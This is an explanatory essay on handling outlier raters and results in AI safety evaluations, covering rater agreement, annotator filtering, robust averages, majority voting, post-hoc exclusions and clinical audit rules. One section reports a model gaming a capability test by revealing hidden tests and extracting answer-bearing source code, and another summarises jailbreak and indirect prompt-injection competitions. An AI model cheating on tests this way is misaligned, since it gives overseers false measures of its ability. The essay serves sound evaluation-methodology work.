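In *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, Guo, Ji and colleagues (2025) test whether raters agree by counting the ratings more than three standard deviations ("three sigma") from the average. The raters were 82 current or former postgraduate students who worked with four language models on research tasks. After each 20-minute session, they rated the model from 1 to 5 on nine aspects, such as accuracy and speed. Guo and colleagues did the count separately for each model and aspect. On most aspects, fewer than 3% of ratings were beyond three standard deviations, which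 they consider evidence of strong agreement and in line with theory.

In a normal distribution, however, only 0.27% of values are three or more standard deviations from the average, so 3% would be 11 times as many as theory predicts. More seriously, the test can't detect widespread disagreement. If half the raters gave a model 1 and the other half gave it 5, the average would be 3 and the standard deviation about 2. Only ratings below −3 or above 9 would count as outliers, so the test would find none and indicate perfect agreement. At most one in nine ratings can be three or more standard deviations from the average, however much the raters disagree.

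The participants also rated their own sessions, so a low rating could come from a strict rater or from a session that went badly. The test can still detect a stray rating, such as a 1 entered by mistake among 4s and 5s. To measure agreement, Guo and colleagues would have needed to have several people rate the same sessions and then calculate a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha.

Two other steps probably raised agreement. People could take part only if their ratings of a practice conversation were close to the standard answers. Guo and colleagues also excluded raters whose ratings of a given model had a rank correlation below 0.4 with other people's, which means they put things in a noticeably different order. The researchers don't say how many raters this removed or why those raters differed.

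### Finding the cause

A high score shows that a rater differs from the others, but not why. Iglewicz and Hoaglin advise looking for the cause of every outlier and, if no cause is clear, keeping the outlier in the analysis even if it looks like an error. Finding the cause can also reveal problems with values that look ordinary. In their hypothetical example of 20 measurements, a wrong instrument setting affected four, but only one of those stood out. Likewise, if the tenth rater had been using an old version of the rubric, other raters with ordinary totals might have been using it too.

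The existing ratings rule out some causes. If the tenth rater had clicked at random, the 20 flags would probably have included only one or two of the six responses that most of the others flagged. They included all six, which would happen by chance about once in 31,000 times. The rater must have been paying attention for at least part of the work.

The rater's attention may still have slipped later. If the evaluator showed the responses in random order and most of the 14 extra flags came near the end, fatigue is a likely cause. Response times can confirm it. A rater who took four seconds over a page of text can't have read it. But a fast rating is weak evidence of inattention when the response is short, and experts may recognise a problem quickly. It helps to compare the rater's time on the disputed responses with their time on others of similar length.

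Attention items are responses with an obvious answer, or instructions such as "mark this one unsafe", that the evaluator mixes in with the other items. One miss is weak evidence of inattention, because a careful rater who misses 3% of such items has a 26% chance of missing at least one of ten. The same rater has only about a 3% chance of missing two or more. The right answer must be beyond dispute, or the item tests the rater's opinions instead of their attention.

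Repeating items shows whether a rater's judgments are stable. The evaluator could show the tenth rater the 14 disputed responses again a week later, mixed with others. A rater who flagged responses at random both times would flag only about two of them again. One who flagged 12 or 13 would have a stable reason, though it might be a bad one. For an automated grader, a better test is to change something irrelevant, such as the response's style or the order of two options, and see whether the verdict changes.

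Sometimes a rater has used the scale backwards. Their ratings then correlate negatively with everyone else's. On a five-point scale, subtracting each of their ratings from 6 makes the correlation positive. In the example, a rater who confused "safe" and "unsafe" would have flagged about 94 responses, so a reversed scale can't explain why the tenth rater flagged 20.

If the ratings are stable and the rater hasn't reversed the scale, the next step is to see which items account for the gap. Extra flags across all subjects suggest a general difference, such as severity. If 12 of the 14 extra flags were about mixing medicines, the rater probably interprets the rubric differently or knows more about the subject. The rater's written reasons can show which. A rater who interprets the rubric differently will refer to a clause in it, while one who knows more can name the dangerous combination, which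 someone else can then look up.

Raters should write down their reasons as they rate, or at least before they learn which of their ratings are unusual. The evaluator should also check whether the rater's training is relevant to the questions. If the tenth rater is the panel's only pharmacist, the other nine raters' agreement that the 14 responses are safe is weak evidence. But a pharmacist's flags on computer security questions should get no extra weight.

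### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The study by Jafari and colleagues from January 2026 shows what such an investigation can find. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying the severity of the problem and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the 360 responses that the three psychiatrists rated. Two of the eight factors they rated were the severity and likelihood of harm, and the other six concerned quality, such as correctness and empathy. The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which response. After finishing all their ratings, each was interviewed for 45 to 60 minutes.

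The pooled ICC(2,1) was 0.269, and individual factors ranged from 0.087 (whether the reply was clear about the limits of AI) to 0.295 (active listening). Even on the best factor, the reliability of the three psychiatrists' averaged ratings was only 0.556. The two harm factors had the lowest single-rater reliability after the one about AI's limits. This may partly reflect how little the responses varied, since each psychiatrist's average score on the harm factors was between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5.

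Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three ratings of each response were from their average, in points on the five-point scale. This measure doesn't depend on how much the responses vary. The table shows the four kinds of risk with the most disagreement and the one with the least.

| Risk | Average distance from the mean rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
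| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Going along with delusions | 0.564 |
| Punishing ADHD behaviour | 0.461 |

Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm, so the psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. But the difference was small. Disagreement was 0.137 points higher for suicide than for ADHD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. Chance could produce such a gap more easily than the interval suggests, because this compares one of the highest of ten categories with the lowest. The figures also cover all eight factors, so they include disagreement about empathy as well as danger.

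The psychiatrists' disagreement wasn't random. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. The correlation between a reply's scores for empathy and for clarity about AI's limits also varied, from 0.90 for Rater B to 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. B seems to have treated the two almost as a single quality, while C judged them separately.

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. B asked whether it would encourage the user to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which the chatbot can't see. Jafari and colleagues call these approaches clinical frameworks, and argue that more training or discussion would resolve the disagreement only by making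 someone give up their framework.

The evidence for this is strongest on clarity about AI's limits, where Rater C gave nearly every response a 2. But the rubric's wording probably contributed. It describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as clearly stating the chatbot's role and recommending professional care when needed. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so Raters A and C could each find support for their reading. Asking about the disclaimer and the referral separately might have produced much closer agreement. The evaluator would still have to decide whether a disclaimer is necessary, but could do so openly.

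The raters' frameworks explain less about their harm scores. A, who put safety first, gave an average of 4.32 for severity of harm, while B gave 3.94 and C gave 4.73. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores to mean that C saw the most danger, which would fit with C's low scores for quality. But their rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. If C followed it, C saw less danger than A or B, and B was the strictest about harm. C could have used the scale backwards, but then C would have considered most of the responses potentially lethal, which is hard to believe. More likely, the researchers misread the direction of their own scale. Correlating C's harm scores with A's and B's would help to show which explanation is right.

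The study has other limitations. No psychiatrist rated any response twice, so it can't show how consistent each one was. The researchers used the interviews, which came after the ratings, to explain differences they had already found. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their framework before they start rating. The researchers could then test the explanation by predicting from each framework which responses its holder would mark down.

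### Filtering crowd annotators

Three psychiatrists who sit through a calibration session and an interview are presumably trying to do a good job, but some annotators on crowdsourcing platforms are not, and there is a strong case for removing those annotators. If careful annotators flag 6% of responses, but one annotator in ten clicks at random and flags half of them, the average failure rate becomes 10.4%. If that tenth instead marks everything safe, the rate falls to 5.4%. Careless labels also damage training. Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even low levels of random noise in people's preferences badly degraded reward models, which developers use to teach a system what people prefer.

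A filter that measures carelessness by disagreement would penalise people for noticing the less popular of two reasonable readings. Jafari and colleagues describe earlier work on annotation, including the CrowdTruth framework, which holds that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the item. They also cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. The items with the most disagreement were often ambiguous or lacked necessary details, so the annotators weren't necessarily careless.

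When failures are rare, a filter based on agreement with the majority can remove a careful rater and keep a careless one. Suppose the majority of the panel of ten flagged only six of the 100 responses as unsafe. A rater who marked everything safe without reading would agree with the majority on 94 responses. The tenth rater, who flagged those six and 14 more, would agree on only 86. A rule that excludes anyone below 90% agreement would remove the tenth rater and keep the one who didn't read the responses.

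In a larger crowd, the same rule can remove a whole group. If a fifth of the annotators recognised a coded insult in those 14 responses, they would all fall below 90%. Filtering would then reduce the share of annotators who considered the responses unsafe from 20% to zero. Where severity varies with background, as in the DICES ratings, the filter could also remove more people from some groups than from others.

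Practice tests carry the same risk if the standard answers come from the majority or from one expert. They are safer when they cover only clear cases, where a wrong answer means the annotator has misunderstood the task.

Filters based on response times, attention items and repeated items avoid most of this problem, because they don't depend on whether an annotator agrees with the others. They can still be unfair to fast readers and to people who change their minds about borderline items, so an evaluator should look for more than one sign of carelessness before removing anyone. Low agreement is still a good way to decide whose work to check.

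### Causes and their signs

A rater may differ for more than one of these reasons, and a sign is stronger when another check supports it.

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Severity | The rater flags nearly everything the others flag, plus borderline responses on most subjects |
| Carelessness | Very short response times, several missed attention items, and different answers to repeated items |
| Fatigue | Extra flags come late in a session and mostly disappear when the rater sees the items again |
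| Reversed scale | Ratings correlate negatively with the other raters', and positively once reversed |
| Different reading of the rubric | The gap is largest on one criterion, and the rater's reasons refer to its wording |
| Different professional or moral view | The gap remains after the evaluator clarifies the wording, and the rater's reasons stay the same |
| Specialist knowledge | Extra flags are in the rater's own field, and the reasons name a danger that someone else can confirm |
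| Bias in an automated grader | Verdicts change with a response's style or position when its content stays the same |

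## What excluding extremes does to the result

Excluding the tenth rater from the hypothetical panel lowers the failure rate from 7.4% to 6.0% and also makes it look much more precise. An approximate 95% interval for a panel's average is:

average ± t × standard deviation ÷ √(number of raters)

The multiplier t is 2.26 for a panel of ten raters and 2.31 for nine. The standard deviation of the raters' totals is 4.58 with the tenth rater and 1.225 without.

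| Raters included | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7.4% | 4.1% to 10.7% |
| Without the tenth | 6.0% | 5.1% to 6.9% |

These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of raters, but not from the choice of prompts. With all ten raters, the interval extends from well under the 7% limit to well over it. Without the tenth rater, the whole interval is under the limit, so the developer could claim a confident pass. Discarding a tenth of the judgments would normally widen an interval slightly, but here it shrinks the interval to less than a third of its original width.

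### False precision

The narrower interval may be correct. If the tenth rater used last year's rubric by mistake, the other nine are the relevant sample, because the evaluator wants to know how people with the right rubric would judge the responses. But suppose one in ten of the people the evaluator could have hired would flag 20 responses, and the rest resemble the other nine. The average among all these people is then 7.4% (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20). An evaluator who removes such raters from every panel will report about 6.0% each time, with an interval that almost never reaches 7.4%.

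A larger panel makes this worse. If ten of 100 raters flag 20 responses each and the evaluator excludes them, the estimate is still 6.0%, but the interval narrows to 5.7–6.3%.

Keeping everyone doesn't fully solve the problem in a small panel, because ten raters are too few to measure how common a rare kind of rater is. About 35% of panels of ten would include no rater of this kind, and they would also report about 6%, with a narrow interval. An evaluator who never excluded anyone would therefore get an interval that includes 7.4% only about 65% of the time, rather than 95%.

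Exclusion also narrows the interval when no rater is unusual. If the totals in a large panel follow a normal distribution and the evaluator drops every rater whose total is more than two standard deviations from the average, the average stays about the same, but the standard deviation of the remaining totals is 12% too small. *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data* warns that researchers usually can't be certain that outliers came from a separate process rather than the tail of a single population.

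When failures are rare, excluding a strict rater can change the failure rate much more than excluding a lenient one. If nine raters flag an average of 6 out of 100 responses and the tenth flags none, excluding the tenth raises the failure rate by 0.6 percentage points. If the tenth instead flags all 100, excluding them lowers it by 9.4 points. A rule that treats strict and lenient raters alike can therefore still make systems look safer on the whole.

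### Averages that resist extremes

An evaluator can use a robust average, which a few extreme values barely affect, instead of excluding a rater. The median of the ten totals is 6. Dropping the highest and lowest totals, 20 and 4, leaves eight that average 6.25. Winsorising one value at each end changes the 20 to an 8 and the 4 to a 5, and the ten totals then average 6.3.

| Method | Failure rate | Approximate 95% interval |
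|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 7.4% | 4.1% to 10.7% |
| Tenth rater excluded | 6.0% | 5.1% to 6.9% |
| Median | 6.0% | 5% to 8% |
| Highest and lowest dropped | 6.25% | 5.2% to 7.3% |
| One value winsorised at each end | 6.3% | 5.2% to 7.4% |

All three robust averages are under the 7% limit, but their intervals extend past it. The formulas for these intervals account for the values that the method dropped or changed, whereas the interval after exclusion is calculated as if only the nine remaining raters had taken part.

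A robust average is more accurate than the ordinary average when the extreme ratings are errors unrelated to the truth. If the tenth rater pressed the wrong button 14 times and the true rate is 6.0%, the ordinary average overestimates it by 1.4 points and the robust averages by at most 0.3. If the 14 responses are dangerous and the true rate is 20%, every method greatly underestimates it, the ordinary average by 12.6 points and the median by 14. The evaluator could find out which case applies only by having the disputed responses judged again.

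The evaluator may also want to know the average judgment of everyone who could have been a rater, including the strict ones. The panel's ordinary average estimates this, while its median estimates what a typical rater would report. When totals are skewed, these two quantities differ, and adding raters won't remove the difference.

Robust averages lose some precision even when there are no errors. If raters' totals follow a normal distribution, the median of a large panel has about 57% more variance than the ordinary average, so it takes about 57% more raters to achieve the same precision. Dropping only the highest and lowest totals loses much less precision.

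### Majority voting

Many evaluators count a response as failing only if most raters flag it. In the panel of ten, six responses meet this rule, so the failure rate is 6%. The 14 lone flags have no effect, just as if the evaluator had excluded the tenth rater. Yet the evaluator can truthfully report that ten raters took part and nobody was excluded. At least four flags from the other nine raters also have no effect, because most of the panel didn't share them. If a single flag were enough for a response to fail, the failure rate would be at least 22%.

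Majority voting reduces false flags. If each rater flags a given safe response by mistake 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of a panel of three does so only 0.7% of the time. But voting can also overrule the few raters who recognise a real danger. The table shows how often a panel would flag a dangerous response, depending on the share of potential raters who would recognise the danger.

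| Share who recognise the danger | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

Adding raters makes a majority vote more reliable if most raters are right, but less likely to catch a danger if most miss it. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a method for red-teaming language models, warns that a majority vote discards the information in raters' disagreements and may overlook minority judgments based on marginalised people's experiences.

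Voting also hides the loss from anyone who uses the data later. A dataset with one label per response doesn't show the 14 flags or how much the raters differed. Publishing the number of flags for each response would take almost no extra work. Readers could then see that 14 responses were each flagged by one rater out of ten, calculate how much the raters differed, and apply a different rule if they wished.

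### Exclusions chosen after seeing the result

Exclusion is selective when the decision to exclude depends on the result. An evaluator whose system fails at 7.4% has a reason to look for an extreme rater to exclude, while one whose system passes at 6.5% does not. Both might have sensible reasons for their decisions, but together such decisions make systems more likely to pass.

Suppose the failure rates that potential raters would give a system are normally distributed, with a mean of 7.5% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The system should fail because the mean is above the 7% limit, but a panel of ten would pass it by chance about 30% of the time. If the evaluator drops the strictest rater whenever the system fails, the system passes about 50% of the time, even though no rater is careless or unusual.

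Evaluators also have many rules for excluding outliers to choose from. *Big little lies*, a compendium of ways researchers get significant results from weak data, cites a review that listed 39 techniques for identifying outliers, each with a choice of cut-offs. *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* simulated experiments with no real difference between two conditions. Trying three ways of handling outliers and counting any significant result as a success doubled the rate of false positives, and trying six tripled it.

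Small samples are especially vulnerable to biased exclusions. *Where Have All the Rodents Gone?* simulated animal experiments with eight animals in each group and a true effect of 0.875 standard deviations. With no animals removed, 37% of experiments gave a significant result. Losing three of the 16 animals at random reduced this to 27%, but removing three in a biased way raised it to about 80%. After biased removal, the significant experiments overestimated the effect by a factor of almost 2.5, compared with 1.7 when all the animals remained. A panel of ten raters is smaller than both the full sample of 16 animals and the 13 left after removal.

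### Comparing two groups

When an evaluator compares two systems, looking for extreme raters separately in each group can create or exaggerate a difference. Suppose one group of ten raters judges an old model, and another group judges its replacement. Their numbers of flags are:

- old model: 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 12
- new model: 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12

The median rule with a cut-off of 3.5 removes the old model's total of 12, which scores 4.0, but keeps the new model's total of 12, which scores 1.5, when it is applied to each group separately. This removal widens the gap between the models' failure rates from 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points and lowers the p-value of a standard test from 0.29 to 0.08. The same rule removes none of the 20 totals when it is applied to all of them together.

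André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, surveyed recent papers in a leading psychology journal and found that researchers often used each of these approaches. He then simulated experiments in which two groups came from the same population, so any significant difference was a false positive. Removing outliers separately within each group produced false-positive rates as high as 43%, instead of the expected 5%. The problem appeared with various sample sizes, statistical tests and cut-offs. André recommends that the exclusion rule be blind to the hypothesis, which here means ignoring which group each value belongs to.

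Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, agrees that removal within groups is wrong but shows that blind removal can also mislead. He repeated the simulations with groups that truly differed by 0.8 points. The values furthest from the overall average are then mostly low values in the lower group and high values in the higher group, so removing them brings the group averages closer together. With 250 observations from normal distributions and a cut-off of two standard deviations, the estimated difference was 18% too small, and only 56% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

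Larger samples made the intervals less likely to contain the true value. In one condition with skewed data, the estimate was 16% too small at every sample size, and the share of intervals containing the true value fell from 86% with the smallest samples to 0% with the largest.

Blind removal can also create a false difference if one group varies more than the other. In simulated experiments with skewed data, equal averages and four times as much variance in one group, a cut-off of three standard deviations led to false positives 61% of the time. The rule removed only high values, and most of them came from the more variable group. This could plausibly happen in safety evaluations. If raters disagree more about one system than about another with the same average failure rate, a shared cut-off will remove more of the strict raters from the disputed system's results and make that system look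 safer.

A second reply, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination* (Villanova, 2023), defends removing outliers within groups in some cases. It points out that André's simulations left out the situation for which earlier researchers had recommended this method, where a shared threshold would worsen selection bias. For example, if 40 raters flag about 6 responses each from a safe system and 10 raters flag about 30 each from an unsafe one, a shared median rule could remove all 10 of the unsafe system's raters. Villanova concludes that the right rule depends on how the bad data arose.

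Karch instead proposes treating errors and outliers as separate problems. Researchers would correct or delete values they know to be wrong, whether or not those values are extreme, and analyze the remaining data with robust methods. He recommends the Yuen–Welch test, which compares trimmed averages and accounts for the trimming when it calculates the uncertainty.

The choice of deletion rule also matters. The median rule is good at finding extreme raters, but deleting values by a median-based rule was among the methods that gave false-positive rates between 10% and about 25% in the simulations for *Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods*. Response times are strongly skewed, so the rates may differ for other data.

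### Novices who succeeded

Excluding extreme performers can remove what an evaluation is meant to find. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

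| Group | Completed | Share | After removing the best performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With language models | 4 of 77 | 5.2% | 0 of 73 |
| Internet only | 5 of 76 | 6.6% | 0 of 71 |

A common rule that excludes anyone more than three standard deviations from the average would remove all nine people who succeeded, or 5.9% of the participants. For a yes-or-no outcome with a success rate of p, each success lies √[(1 − p) ÷ p] standard deviations above the average, which is 4.3 for the group with language models and 3.8 for the other. In any large group, the rule removes every success when fewer than 10% of people succeed.

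Robust averages would also miss the few successes. The median outcome in both groups is failure, and dropping the best and worst 10% of participants leaves only failures. Someone who excluded the successes and treated the remaining 73 people as the full sample could claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 4% of novices complete the sequence with language models, although the observed rate was 5.2%.

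Excluding even one successful participant from the internet group would make the two groups' success rates nearly equal, at 5.2% and 5.3%. The ratio between the groups' rates in the trial was 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the language models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that so few successes limit what the trial can show, and they warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

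Hong and colleagues also reported results with and without 25 participants who left early or attended too few sessions. In the main analysis, these participants were counted as not completing the sequence. A separate analysis covered only the other 128. Excluding the 25 affected the result for one of the three core tasks, growing cells.

| Participants included | With language models | Internet only | P-value |
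|---|---|---|---|
| All 153 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The 128 with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The benefit is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 only in the smaller analysis. That analysis may be useful for estimating how much the models help people who persist. But people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which tools they had, so the remaining groups may differ in other ways, such as determination. Hong and colleagues had a blinded committee decide who met the attendance rule, so they could not choose exclusions to suit the result.

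### Runs in which the model cheated

An evaluator may also have to decide whether to exclude some of a system's own attempts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems' capabilities, measures a system's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated. In some runs, for example, it revealed hidden tests or extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

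| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding cheating runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them without cheating as it did on the rest. If a model makes ten attempts at a task, succeeds honestly in three, fails in one and cheats in six, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 90% if it counts as success. Discarding the six gives 75%, based on only four attempts. For METR, discarding the cheating runs also left no data for several informative long tasks.

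METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring what the model did within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model could have done if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheating as success measures neither, since a model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can work one out.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. To judge that the model was not far beyond other leading systems, it relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The cheating was an important result, because METR detected it more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. A table that showed only the 71-hour figure would leave out the cheating.

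### The most successful attackers

In red-teaming, a few people often supply much of the data. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 15% of participants made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. The 80% includes failed attacks, so it may reflect persistence more than skill.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in a later competition, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 language models to break their rules. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, an average of about 31 successes each. On the leaderboard from Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, the top ten each had between 835 and 924 "unique breaks", for a total of 8,955. If breaks and successes are the same unit, about 0.5% of participants achieved about 14% of the successes. Skill may be even more concentrated than this, because the top five all tied at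 924, which suggests that they had run out of targets.

A 2026 competition tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material such as emails and websites. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by CAISI, the US government centre that helped to analyse the data.

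Removing the best attackers would lower every model's measured attack success rate and might remove the only successes against the hardest targets. Developers most need to know about those successes, because a real attacker may be just as skilled and may share a working method with less skilled people.

The best attackers can still distort a comparison between models, because participants chose their own targets. Most models in the 2026 competition had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear correlation with a model's attack rate. But several of the best attackers may have concentrated on the same model. Evaluators could address this without removing anyone by having the same people attack every model, or by replaying successful attacks against the other models, as the researchers did after the competition. If one person's repeated use of a single trick inflates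 the attack rate, evaluators can count distinct methods and keep that person's results.

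## How clinical audits and examinations treat extremes

A national clinical audit compares hospitals on a measure such as deaths after surgery, and some hospital always has the worst result. That hospital may have given poor care, treated sicker patients, submitted faulty data or had bad luck, and its managers have a strong incentive to argue that poor care was not the cause. Audits in England and Wales therefore decide in advance who checks an extreme result, how long each check may take, and what would justify withdrawing the result.

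### From alarm to publication

The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP) commissions these audits from specialist teams. Under HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (updated October 2025), each team sets an expected level of performance, such as an external standard or the average of all hospitals. A result between two and three standard deviations from that level is an "alert", and one more than three away is an "alarm".

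After an alert, an audit does little more than message the hospital's lead clinician, although English audits also report alerts about deaths to the regulator, the Care Quality Commission. An alarm starts a process with a deadline for each step.

| Step | Who acts | Working days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data handling and the analysis | Audit team | 10 |
| Inform the hospital's lead clinician and share the data | Audit team | 5 |
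| Reply in writing with any data errors or explanation | Lead clinician | 25 |
| Review the reply, then confirm or withdraw the alarm | Audit team | 20 |
| Notify the chief executive and the national authorities | Audit team | 5 |
| Publish the result with the hospital's name | Audit team | On the report's publication date |

The five timed steps add up to 65 working days, or 13 weeks. The lead clinician may reply with data errors or a "justifiable explanation". The audit team withdraws the alarm only if the original data were wrong and a new analysis of the corrected data no longer produces one. If the corrected result is still more than three standard deviations out, the alarm remains. It also remains if the data were right and the hospital has a good explanation, which the audit then publishes next to the result. The audit publishes the result without waiting for the hospital to finish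 its own investigation, and if the hospital never replies, the audit reports that too.

If evaluators treated raters the same way, they would correct flags that the tenth rater in the hypothetical panel had entered in the wrong column. If the rater had read the rubric in an unusual way, they would keep the rater and publish the rater's reasons.

*NATCAN Outlier Policy* (Parry, Nossiter and colleagues, 2025) describes how the national cancer audits apply HQIP's rules. When corrected data show that a hospital flagged as an outlier is not one, the audit leaves the hospital's result out of the tables and publishes the reason for the omission. It also asks the hospital for a formal response and publishes that.

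Since 2024, HQIP has had audits report complete non-participation as an outlier in its own right. A hospital that sends nothing for a measure it should have reported gets the same treatment as one with a confirmed alarm, starting with the letter to its chief executive. Otherwise, a hospital with bad results could avoid this process by sending no data. Similarly, a rater who skips the hardest responses may have an ordinary failure rate on the rest, so an evaluator looking for extreme raters should also count the items each rater left blank.

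The cancer audits are more cautious than HQIP about alerts. They don't formally notify the regulator of a single year's alert about deaths, because the risk of a false positive is high, and act only on alerts in two or more consecutive years. A hospital with average performance would fall beyond the alert limit on the bad side by chance in about 2.5% of years, but in both of two given consecutive years only about 0.06% of the time. Repetition is weaker evidence if the audit has adjusted badly for the hospital's patients, since that error will probably recur the next year. HQIP describes any flag as a starting point for investigation, not a definitive judgement.

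### Funnel plots

A small hospital can have a very high or low death rate by luck, so audits use wider limits for hospitals with fewer patients. If p is the expected rate and n is the number of patients, the standard error of a hospital's rate is:

s = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

The hospital's score is the distance between its observed rate and p, divided by s. On a funnel plot, each hospital is a dot, with the number of patients on the horizontal axis and the rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks p, and the limits are curves on either side of it:

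limits = p ± k × s

Audits usually set k at about 2 for alerts and 3 for alarms. The curves get closer together as n increases.

For raters, n is the number of responses judged and p is the expected share of flags. If p is 6% and a rater flags 4 of 20 responses, s is 5.3 percentage points and the score is (20 − 6) ÷ 5.3, or 2.6. If another rater flags 20 of 100, s is 2.4 points and the score is 5.9. Both raters flagged 20% of the responses they judged, but the first score would be an alert and the second an alarm.

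The formula exaggerates how unusual the first rater is. A score of 2.6 or higher should occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, but a rater with a true flagging rate of 6% would flag at least 4 of 20 responses about 2.9% of the time. In a group of 30 such raters, the chance that at least one does so is about 59%. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson et al., 2012) describes how to calculate limits from exact probabilities, which works better when the expected number of events is this small.

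The formula also assumes that each rater judges a separate random sample of responses. The ten raters in the hypothetical panel all judged the same 100 responses, so they had the same mix of easy and difficult ones. The totals of the nine ordinary raters have a standard deviation of 1.2 flags, half the 2.4 that the formula predicts. The limits on a funnel plot would therefore be too wide for that panel. Funnel plots are more useful in large evaluations that assign responses at random and in which some raters judge far more responses than others.

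### Overdispersion

Hospitals usually differ by more than chance alone would produce, which statisticians call overdispersion. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to software for drawing funnel plots, gives an example using patients' length of stay at 54 American hospitals. Twenty-five of the hospitals are outliers when the plot's limits allow only for chance, but only nine are when the limits also allow for overdispersion.

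Spiegelhalter and colleagues list several causes of overdispersion, which is variation greater than chance would produce. The audit may have adjusted poorly for differences between patients, or the measure may depend more on hospital policy than on chance. With enough patients, even trivial differences between hospitals exceed chance variation. The quality of care may also differ. Raters' scores are almost certain to be overdispersed, since ordinary differences in how severely raters score are enough to cause it.

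One correction stretches the limits by a constant factor. If z is a hospital's score and there are I hospitals, the amount of overdispersion is:

φ = (sum of all z²) ÷ I

If chance explains all the variation, φ is about 1. If φ is higher, the limits become:

limits = p ± k × s × √φ

The other correction assumes that hospitals' true rates vary around p with a standard deviation of τ:

limits = p ± k × √(s² + τ²)

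An estimate of τ² comes from the same scores. With w = 1 ÷ s² for each hospital:

τ² = [I × φ − (I − 1)] ÷ [sum of w − (sum of w²) ÷ (sum of w)]

If this is negative, τ is set to zero. For hospitals of equal size, τ² is roughly s² × (φ − 1), the part of the variation that chance does not explain.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the second correction because it usually fits the data better. It also changes the shape of the plot, because having more patients reduces s but not τ, so the limits for large hospitals stop getting narrower. *Stafford Hospital*, in Significance, compares the resulting plot to a fallen oak instead of a funnel.

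The table shows the effect for a rater who flags 20% of responses when the expected rate is 6%.

| Responses judged | Score if raters differ only by chance | Score if τ is 3 points | Score if τ is 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 18.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

If raters' true flagging rates typically differ from the average by six points, this rater never reaches the alarm limit, however many responses they judge. An evaluator who ignored overdispersion would call the same rater an extreme outlier. The score of 5.9 shows only that luck doesn't explain the rater's 20 flags. Whether the rater is unusual compared with other raters depends on τ, the spread of raters' true flagging rates.

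### Estimating the normal spread without the extremes

Extreme hospitals inflate φ and τ, which can widen the limits enough that those hospitals fall within them. This masking effect also makes the three-standard-deviation rule fail in small panels. Spiegelhalter and colleagues avoid it by winsorising the most extreme scores, such as the top and bottom 10%, before estimating the overdispersion. They then compare every hospital's original score, including those of the extreme hospitals, with the resulting limits.

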